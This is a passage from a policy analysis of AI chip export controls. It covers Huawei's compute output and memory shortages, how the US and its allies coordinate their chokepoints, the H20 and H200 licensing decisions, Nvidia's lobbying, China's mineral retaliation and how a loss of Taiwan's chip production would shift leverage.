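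Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. By the table's figures, chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's compute that year. To replace that compute, Huawei will have to use Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or slower chips. The size of the smuggled supply is very uncertain because Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors. But even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

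### The data centre at Horinger

A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia can be used to check these estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, puts its computing power as equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, the power for its computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

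Epoch AI estimated how much power the buildings can use by measuring their cooling equipment in satellite images, which indicates how much heat they can shed. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports an estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. The site's backup generators can supply 230 megawatts and its substation 304, so the estimate is plausible. The type of chip is less certain because satellite images don't show it. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's sales that there are about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B at the site.

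TSMC made the vast majority of those two models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, so one of China's showpiece sites for domestic computing probably runs mostly on Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

Horinger reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, two years after the world's largest AI data centre reached that capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about three years after the world's largest did. On this measure Huawei is falling further behind, though a site with Nvidia chips could be larger. At its August 2026 capacity and the 30% efficiency used in the earlier examples, Horinger would need about 16 months for a training run of 10^27 operations.

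### What could speed China up

In September 2026, Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). If performance doubles as planned, the chip will roughly match an H100 in 8-bit calculation, less than five years after the H100 went on sale. But while memory is scarce, a better chip increases the total computing power Huawei can produce only if it delivers more compute per gigabyte of memory.

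Larger clusters can make up for some of the weakness of individual chips. Huawei's new system joins 8,192 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. On paper, the Huawei system has about 17 times the computing power of a Blackwell Ultra rack. But data moving between distant chips has to share connections, so the real advantage depends on keeping most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei is also deploying a cluster of 256,000 chips, according to the Russian article *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска*. If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, the cluster would have about 130,000 H100e of computing power, less than the American site Colossus 1 had in February 2025.

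Power is an advantage for China. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips for the same electricity, so a Chinese data centre needs far more power for the same result. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy but the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. Abundant power lets China use inefficient chips that an American company might find too expensive to run, but neither power nor bigger clusters increase the number of chips China has.

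More memory would raise China's output of AI chips. In a scenario Epoch AI calls optimistic, China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030. That is up to 20 times Huawei's present output, but still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Sceptics have also been wrong before about how many chips Huawei would make. McGuire's high assumption for 2025 was 800,000 Ascend chips, twice Huawei's reported target, and SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now think Huawei made about that many. Huawei could do so largely because it had foreign parts, which it is about to lose.

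### Whether the controls sped up substitution

The controls very probably increased demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in a year, and DeepSeek turned to Huawei when it couldn't get new American chips. More customers bring Huawei revenue and engineers who find faults in its software.

But demand for Chinese chips also had causes other than American export controls. China's government named AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan, five years before the main controls, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Beijing has also pushed companies away from Nvidia, according to a September 2025 AFP report on SpaceDaily. Even Chinese commentary is divided on how much the controls matter. Global Times has written in the same month that tighter controls are accelerating self-sufficiency and that substitution is irreversible whether the United States tightens or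 relaxes them.

The controls also work against each other. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers customers, while a ban on equipment and HBM limits what they can make. The United States imposed the main restrictions on chips and equipment together in October 2022, so nobody can observe their separate effects. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC. It would then have better chips today, but SMIC would have less experience making advanced chips. That would count as slower substitution if substitution means manufacturing the chips, but not if it means designing them.

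Memory offers a rough comparison. Chinese buyers can still import ordinary DRAM, yet CXMT almost doubled its share of the world market in a year, so state money and high prices can help Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones even without an embargo on the product. The United States did restrict HBM, and two years later no Chinese company makes it in volume. This doesn't support the idea that an embargo is what makes Chinese industry catch up. It also doesn't show that the embargo slowed China down, because HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM and CXMT needs restricted equipment for both.

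The best-supported effect of the controls is that they moved Chinese customers to Huawei sooner. There is much weaker evidence that they will let China do without foreign suppliers sooner, since SMIC still lacks EUV machines and Huawei still relies on foreign memory. If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, the embargo will have left China short of HBM for about four years, but American officials will still not know how long the shortage would have lasted without the embargo.

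## Whether the states and firms that control the supply will act together

Five governments and a handful of companies control the main chokepoints in the supply, and they have different things to gain and lose. China is short of memory and advanced chipmaking machines partly because foreign companies aren't allowed to sell them there. If enough of these governments and companies decided the sales were worth more than the restrictions, they could end that shortage without any Chinese breakthrough.

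### How refusals combine

Every supplier at a given step in the supply chain has to refuse to sell, because a buyer needs only one seller. Suppose each of the three main HBM makers has a 90% chance of keeping to the controls for the next five years, and each decides independently. The chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73%.

By contrast, controls on separate steps are much more reliable together than any one is alone, because a Chinese chipmaker needs both memory and lithography machines, and a shortage of either holds it back. If ASML also has a 90% chance of keeping to the controls, the chance that both refusals fail is 0.1 × 0.27, or just under 3%.

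The real risk is higher because the decisions aren't independent. A single trade deal or threat of retaliation can weaken several refusals at once. A buyer can also get around these refusals by buying finished chips. If the United States sells China an Nvidia H200, China benefits from Dutch lithography, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory. American decisions about finished chips can therefore undo restrictions that other countries made sacrifices to impose.

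Whether a country keeps refusing to sell chips depends partly on what it expects the other suppliers to do. Suppose it loses s in sales by refusing, and gains security worth d only if all the others refuse too. If it puts the probability of that at q, refusing is worthwhile when q × d is greater than s. With d = 10 and s = 4, the country should refuse as long as q is above 40%. Because q falls when another country seems about to sell, one wavering government can lead others to sell even if they would have preferred to keep refusing.

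### What each holder could lose

China is a much more important market for the toolmakers than for Nvidia. It bought 23% of the equipment that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. China's share was worth about €1.9 billion. Taiwan bought 32%, South Korea 31% and the United States 13%. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its machine revenue for all of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*.

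Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, got roughly 40% of its revenue from China in the year to March 2025. Chinese factories were buying unusually large amounts of equipment then, so that percentage may have fallen since.

Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. That was about 2% of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue, though the sales figure excludes other products, such as gaming cards. Huang complained in 2025 that the controls had closed a $50 billion Chinese market to American companies, which would be only about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current annual rate.

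| Holder | What it controls | Main commercial interest in China | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip design, chip-design software, some chipmaking equipment and HBM | Sales of chips and equipment | Losing access to critical minerals |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and most advanced deep ultraviolet machines | About a fifth of ASML's machine revenue | Retaliation against European industry |
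| Japan | Wafer-coating machines, other equipment and chip chemicals | A large share of toolmakers' sales | Losing access to rare earths |
| South Korea | Most HBM | Memory sales and Korean-owned factories in China | Pressure on those factories and consumer boycotts |
| Taiwan | Most leading-edge fabrication and packaging | Sales of less advanced chips | Military attack |

China has already put economic pressure on several of the smaller countries that control part of the supply. Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010 during a maritime dispute. In 2017, China closed dozens of stores owned by the Korean company Lotte after South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers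 warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention within two months. None of these disputes was about AI chips, but they are good evidence that resisting China can cost a country far more than the sales it gives up.

For now, lost sales to China are fairly easy to bear. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, so other customers could take up much of the capacity it now uses for China. If spending on AI collapsed, Chinese orders would matter much more, and companies would press their governments harder to allow those sales.

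The United States applies its own law abroad, which reduces the number of governments that have to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for American lawmakers, describes the main tool, the foreign-produced direct product rule. It requires an American licence for certain products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The US government applied it in 2020 to chips made for Huawei and extended it in 2024 to more chips and chipmaking equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American equipment, so the rule covers companies whose own governments might allow a sale.

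South Korean companies are exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. The United States let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences, then withdrew that permission effective at the end of 2025. The South Korean government would put those factories at risk from Washington if it defied the American controls, and might anger Beijing if it enforced them strictly.

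The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would put more pressure on allies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that American officials would first negotiate with these allies over chipmaking equipment, then impose controls directly on their companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron would also need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft of the bill would have banned such work.

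Pressure like this can make up for some disagreement among the states and firms that control the supply. But it also gives allied companies a reason to design American parts out of their products, just as chip controls give China a reason to do without Nvidia.

It also works less well on countries that chips only pass through. According to The Korea Times, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. Singapore has helped American investigators, but it decides for itself whom to charge.

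### How firmly Washington has refused

The other holders depend heavily on American policy, so they have good reason to watch how consistently Washington applies its own controls.

As the United States tightened its export controls, Nvidia kept designing chips that the latest rule allowed it to sell to China. The controls of October 2022 covered its A100 and H100, so Nvidia made versions it could still sell there by cutting the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Biden administration extended the controls to those versions a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fewer computing cores but fast memory, so it was still good at running models.

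The Biden administration's worldwide chip export rule of January 2025 exempted only 18 partner countries. Days before the rule was due to take effect in May, the Trump administration announced that it would not be enforced. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that the government did not formally replace the rule until November 2026. In the 18 months between, data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

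The H20 reversal was faster. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025, agreed to resume sales in July, and approved the sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. The government also lifted new restrictions on chip-design software in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over security controls.

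In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, with the government taking 25%. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that he said this would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, replied that reports of Huawei's progress had influenced the decision even though Huawei had relied on illegally obtained foreign parts. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that Moolenaar also predicted Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards. The estimates of Huawei's production show that he was right at least about the foreign parts.

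Part of this dispute was about what to compare the chips with. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argued the chips were generations behind the latest American technology. During the H20 dispute, Moolenaar had argued that officials should compare exports with the best chip China can make in large numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, but it has roughly twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips. Moolenaar's comparison is more useful for judging how much a sale would help China, since China can't buy Rubin chips.

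### Approved chips and delivered chips

Under a January 2026 rule, officials decided H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

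Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and US officials approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures in November. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent was cleared to receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, together about 31% of the approved chips. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with military backing, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

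If the sellers had delivered all those chips, China would have received at least as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

But hardly any of the approved chips had arrived by the middle of the year. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that sellers had delivered none of the H200s by May, and that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of sales later, then stopped shipping the chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those sales would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approved total.

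The approvals are therefore good evidence of how far American policy had loosened, but not of how much compute China gained. They also don't show which government prevented delivery. American officials attached strict conditions, while Beijing withheld approval for many H200s to enter China.

The government receives its 25% share only if it approves sales, which gives it a financial reason to approve them. At the same assumed price, it would have collected about $6.6 billion from all 879,868 chips. That is small compared with the federal budget, so the money alone probably didn't drive the policy. The share's legal basis is also doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a separate law bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for export licences.

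American policy has been steadier on the most advanced technology. Trump refused Nvidia's request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and the restrictions on EUV machines and HBM remained. The other states and firms that control the supply can therefore still expect American support for the tightest controls, but they have little reason to assume a restriction will last once a technology is one or two generations old.

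### Nvidia and Congress

Nvidia has lobbied against restrictions on its sales for years. In 2025, with White House support, it led a campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy advanced AI chips before companies could ship them to China. Eastland reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the act detrimental to the United States, though he told Banks in December 2026 that he didn't remember saying so.

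Nvidia also opposed the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says it never put anything in writing. Still, Nvidia acknowledged in December 2025 that its software could identify the country where a chip was operating, so the technical objection looks weak.

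Nvidia had commercial reasons to resist compulsory checks. The checks could reveal chips that it would rather not account for, and foreign customers might dislike hardware that sends information to the American government. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople. Because these staff gain from sales, they may have little interest in finding problems.

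Several inquiries increased the pressure in late 2026. The Justice and Commerce Departments were criminally investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents handled the case at first, but that it went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats also began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

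Huang testified before a Senate committee on 3 December about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and three House committees also planned to question him. He had resigned as chief executive in November, then returned 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him. Their intervention will make it harder for the other states and firms that control the supply to believe that the American government acts independently of the company it regulates, though it doesn't show that either man relaxed enforcement for Nvidia.

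Nvidia changed its position just before the hearings. It said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery, in addition to requiring some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company also supported legislation to give the government's new limits on remote access a firmer legal basis. Even if the tracking tool works well, it covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia makes each year.

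Congress was also close to making chip tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March, and on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the defence bill. The bill was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Match Act. As of 4 December none of the three was law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

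The Chip Security Act would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, and it would not let officials disable a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

The AI Overwatch Act matters more for American resolve. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The version Eastland describes would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell for at least 18 months, while an earlier version described by Lau and colleagues would have banned them permanently. Either ban would be harder for a president to trade away than a Commerce Department rule, but one that can expire after 18 months gives allies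 much less assurance than a permanent one.

### China's power to retaliate

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Manufacturers use such materials in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets.

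In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened the restrictions in October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the mineral ban and the wider rare earth controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only until January 2027.

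By extending the suspension of its mineral export ban for only short periods, China can keep threatening to restore the ban while the two governments negotiate. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who notes that China still requires licences and still forbids exports for American military use.

This leverage has worked at least once, when the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software to get rare earth magnets. But China can't veto American chip policy. The Trump administration issued the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres when the mineral suspensions were about to expire. China said the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. About a week later, it extended the mineral suspension.

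China also limits how much it buys from the United States. After American officials approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of the regulator's approval of a 2020 merger. Those terms required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which could conflict with American controls and help them build a stockpile.

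These refusals may partly be a negotiating tactic, as McGuire thought. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China was pressing the United States at about the same time to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. If China resists buying finished chips but asks for the memory to make its own, it probably wants independence more than supply. The holders could therefore get more in negotiations by offering memory or equipment than H200s, but they would give up longer-lasting leverage.

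### Whether controls built for competition can govern AI

American chip controls mostly restrict buyers by nationality, but governing AI would require rules about what developers do, wherever they are. A Chinese company that tested its models carefully and protected them well still couldn't buy a Blackwell chip, while an American company can buy as many as it can afford, with no safety conditions attached.

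The legislation reflects this purpose. Mast's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), defines "allied" countries and countries "of concern", starting with China. The AI Overwatch Act's aims include keeping chips from hostile militaries and encouraging allies to rely mainly on American AI systems, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*. The January rule on the H200 likewise protects supplies for American customers but doesn't require Chinese buyers to limit what they train. China therefore can't regain access by changing how it regulates AI, whereas it could under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

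The United States could restrain its own AI developers through ordinary laws, without chip controls. Congress is considering some such laws. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to audits when AI systems help to build their successors. But these laws would not by themselves give China a way to check that American developers were really being restrained.

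The tools now being built for export controls could help with that, since an international agreement would also need records of who owns chips and ways to confirm where they are. But the Chip Security Act would track only chips sent abroad, and most AI compute goes to the United States, so the tracking would miss most of what a foreign government would want to verify. Foster's proposal for operating licences could close this gap if it also covered American data centres.

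The Netherlands could in principle make safety limits on American developers a condition of selling EUV machines, and Taiwan or South Korea could do the same with chips or memory. But these countries depend on the United States for military protection, and their companies depend on American spending on AI. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea account for 63% of ASML's equipment sales, and those customers are expanding partly to supply American AI companies.

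Limits that applied to everyone would also cost the companies that control the supply much more. Refusing to sell advanced chips to China now affects a small part of Nvidia's business. A worldwide limit on frontier training would threaten its sales to the American companies that buy much of the rest of its chips. Nvidia's willingness to give up $2.4 billion a quarter in China is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its best customers.

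Better evidence would be an American law requiring chips to be tracked as closely at home as abroad, or an offer to sell chips to Chinese developers who meet the same safety rules as American developers. The three measures that Congress was preparing to pass in December include neither.

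## What happens to the leverage if Taiwan's production is lost

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips. This makes controls easier to enforce, because officials can deal with one manufacturer in one place. But a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could leave governments with hardly any new chips to supply or withhold.

ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, estimates that Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips, while a Bloomberg Economics report in Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62% for the most advanced ones. The figures probably differ because the two sources define the top category differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips, since *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that virtually all the chips used for the leading AI models come from Taiwan.

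### Blockade, destruction, seizure and earthquake

In a blockade, the factories survive but can't import supplies or export chips. Rhodium Group notes that a blockade would severely disrupt almost all of Taiwan's trade in goods and services, which was worth $922 billion in 2021. Everyone would lose access to new chips, unless China let through the shipments it wanted. TSMC could resume production once fuel, materials and staff could move again, but China might demand concessions before lifting the blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, suggests that the United States might agree to loosen its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. The holders could lose their leverage through such concessions even if all their machines were intact.

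If bombing destroyed the factories, nobody could use them, including China. The same post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate looks optimistic. TSMC can now build a factory abroad in four to five quarters, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), but it does so with its own engineers and a working base in Taiwan. ASML also expects more orders than it can fill in 2027 and 2028, even without a war.

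China might instead seize the factories intact. It would still need help to run them, because TSMC's equipment comes from the United States and its allies, as the AI Futures Project points out. The machines might work for a while on spare parts already in Taiwan. China would also need TSMC's engineers, who would be hard to replace and might refuse to cooperate. Idle EUV machines would still be useful to copy, since the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen already contains parts from older ASML machines.

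A peaceful takeover could be worse for the United States, because the engineers would probably keep working and China would then control a chokepoint on which American AI companies depend. Washington could threaten to cut off the supply of parts, but doing so would also stop chip production. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a report on a tabletop exercise, found that the United States generally had no good response to peaceful or contested unification unless someone had already invested in factories elsewhere.

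An earthquake would be the easiest loss to recover from, since foreign suppliers would want to help. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70% of its equipment within ten hours. A worse earthquake might stop production for months. Chinese factories would keep running and could still import machines, so China's relative position might improve more than in a war.

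| Event | Who loses new chips | Chips already in use | Who could restart production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Everyone, unless China makes exceptions | Owners keep them, but China may lose those it rents abroad | TSMC, after the blockade ends |
| Destruction | Everyone TSMC supplies | Owners keep them, but China probably loses those it rents abroad | TSMC's surviving engineers and foreign toolmakers, over years |
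| Seizure | The United States and its allies at once, and China too if the factories stop | Owners keep them, but China probably loses those it rents abroad | China in part, and fully only with foreign parts and TSMC's engineers |
| Earthquake | TSMC's customers | Owners and renters keep them | TSMC and its foreign suppliers, in days to months |

### Which economy is more exposed

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

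An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other, so researchers can use it to find indirect dependence on chips. Suppose chips bought directly make up 2% of the value of a car, electronic parts make up another 10%, and chips make up 20% of the value of those parts. The car's total dependence is 2% + 10% × 20%, or 4%. For whole economies, researchers put the direct purchases in a matrix A and add up every round of suppliers, I + A + A² + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹.

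China's high exposure makes sense because it exports more computers, phones and similar goods than any other country, and its factories need chips to make them. Other estimates also show China suffering more, but by a smaller margin. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%, a ratio of 1.7. A 2022 industry report put the losses from a blockade at 16% for China and 11% for the United States, according to Finviz.

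Neither comparison tests Epoch AI's figure directly. Bloomberg's method, which The Columbian describes for an earlier version of the estimate, counts trade barriers and financial shocks as well as the loss of chips. It also starts from input-output tables, so it may share some errors with Epoch AI's approach.

Tables of this kind measure trade in an ordinary year, so they are a rough guide to a crisis. They understate the damage if a missing five-dollar chip prevents a whole car from being built, and overstate it if manufacturers have stockpiles or can redesign their products. They also count a million dollars of AI chips the same as a million dollars of washing machine chips. Most importantly for AI, annual purchases leave out chips already in use, and official statistics miss most smuggled chips. The factor of 2.7 therefore helps estimate which economy would suffer more, but is of little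 use for estimating which country would have more compute for AI.

### Which side would have more AI chips

*Taiwan war timelines* argues that a war might disrupt Chinese chipmaking less than everyone else's chip supply. An American blockade would make Chinese production harder, but stopping production would probably require bombing the factories. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since a war could damage China's economy more than America's and still damage America's supply of new AI chips more than China's. America's supply is more exposed because Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, while Huawei's now come mainly from factories in China.

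Chinese production would still be vulnerable. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, and a war would very likely end those imports and foreign servicing of the machines. Memory would also remain a problem. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output of HBM3, a generation of memory from 2022, is usable. China could probably keep making about as many AI chips as before, but increasing production would be much harder.

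The United States would also start with far more chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the US has more than 30 million H100 equivalents, at least ten times China's total, even counting the chips China has imported or rents abroad.

Suppose the United States has 30 million H100e and gets no more, while China has 3 million and makes another million in the first year. If Chinese output then doubled every year, China would catch up in just under five years, even if no American chips failed. If Chinese output didn't grow, the American lead would last until most of the chips wore out, after three to six years. The lead would therefore last several years after the factories were lost, which might be long enough to build new ones.

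However, the lead would no longer give the United States the same leverage. It couldn't offer China large shipments of new chips in return for a promise, and an arrangement like the Secure Chips Agreement would have little to give its members. Control over access would move from chipmakers to the companies that own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government could offer rented compute as a reward and withdraw it later, but only if those companies gave up scarce capacity they wanted for themselves.

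Other holders of leverage might also become less willing to cooperate. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's chip export boom exposed to U.S.-led AI supply chain risks*, the Bank of Korea calls Taiwan the link between Korean chipmakers and American buyers. Semiconductors made up almost half of South Korea's exports in October 2026. If TSMC stopped packaging Korean memory into American AI chips, South Korea would need other customers for that memory, and China needs it.

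### Whether the chips deter an attack

Many people in Taiwan think its chip industry makes an attack less likely, an idea called the "silicon shield". An attack that interrupted the chip supply would damage China's own economy and give other countries a strong reason to defend the island. The long peace is weak evidence for this idea, since China also didn't invade in the decades before Taiwan made advanced chips. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield could become a trap for the United States as a defender of the island.

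Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls weaken the shield. If China can't buy the best chips from Taiwan, it loses less by stopping their production. If Chinese leaders also believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they may want to stop that production. The incentive would be strongest before American factories could replace Taiwan's, and Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027.

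Their argument can be put as a comparison. Let k be what China would lose from an interruption in Taiwan's chip supply, m the harm to American AI, and w how much China values each unit of that harm. The chips deter an attack as long as k is greater than w × m. Export controls reduce k, while a fiercer race increases w.

The estimates of economic damage suggest that k is still large. American controls cover advanced AI chips, but Chinese factories still depend on Taiwan for many other kinds. Only a very high w would outweigh an 11% fall in China's output. The controls therefore seem to have weakened the shield without removing it, though a leader who thought the AI race would decide everything might accept even that fall in output.

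Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will matter most to Beijing's decision. They also point to China's weak economy, doubts about its armed forces, and the possibility that its leaders think predictions about advanced AI are exaggerated. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* quotes an American intelligence assessment that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

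War could also come for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case relaxing the chip controls would do little to prevent it. *Taiwan war timelines* cites a prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030, but calls the first figure a bit high.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make the business case for stability, including to Beijing. That case is easier to make if China also benefits from Taiwan's chip factories. It is difficult for Washington to ask China to protect those factories while denying it the AI chips they make.

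### How much production has moved

TSMC is reducing the danger by building factories abroad, mainly in Arizona. Its first factory there makes 4-nanometre chips and was already contributing to profits in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A second was due to receive equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and a third in September 2027. TSMC expects the second factory to make 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027, according to ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*.

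TSMC has promised to spend $265 billion in the United States, and the site could eventually have ten chip factories and two packaging plants. But TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that the company gave no construction timetable for the latest $100 billion, and that each factory for 2-nanometre chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Hartware reports that plants outside Taiwan could account for about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. About 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer processes could be in the United States by 2030.

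Even the first Arizona factory could make enough silicon to match Huawei. Huawei's output in 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, equivalent to 350,000 Blackwells, which need 700,000 large dies. A wafer holds roughly 60 such dies, and about 26 would work at the defect rate used in the first section. Matching Huawei would therefore take about 2,300 wafers a month. When TSMC announced the factory in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there.

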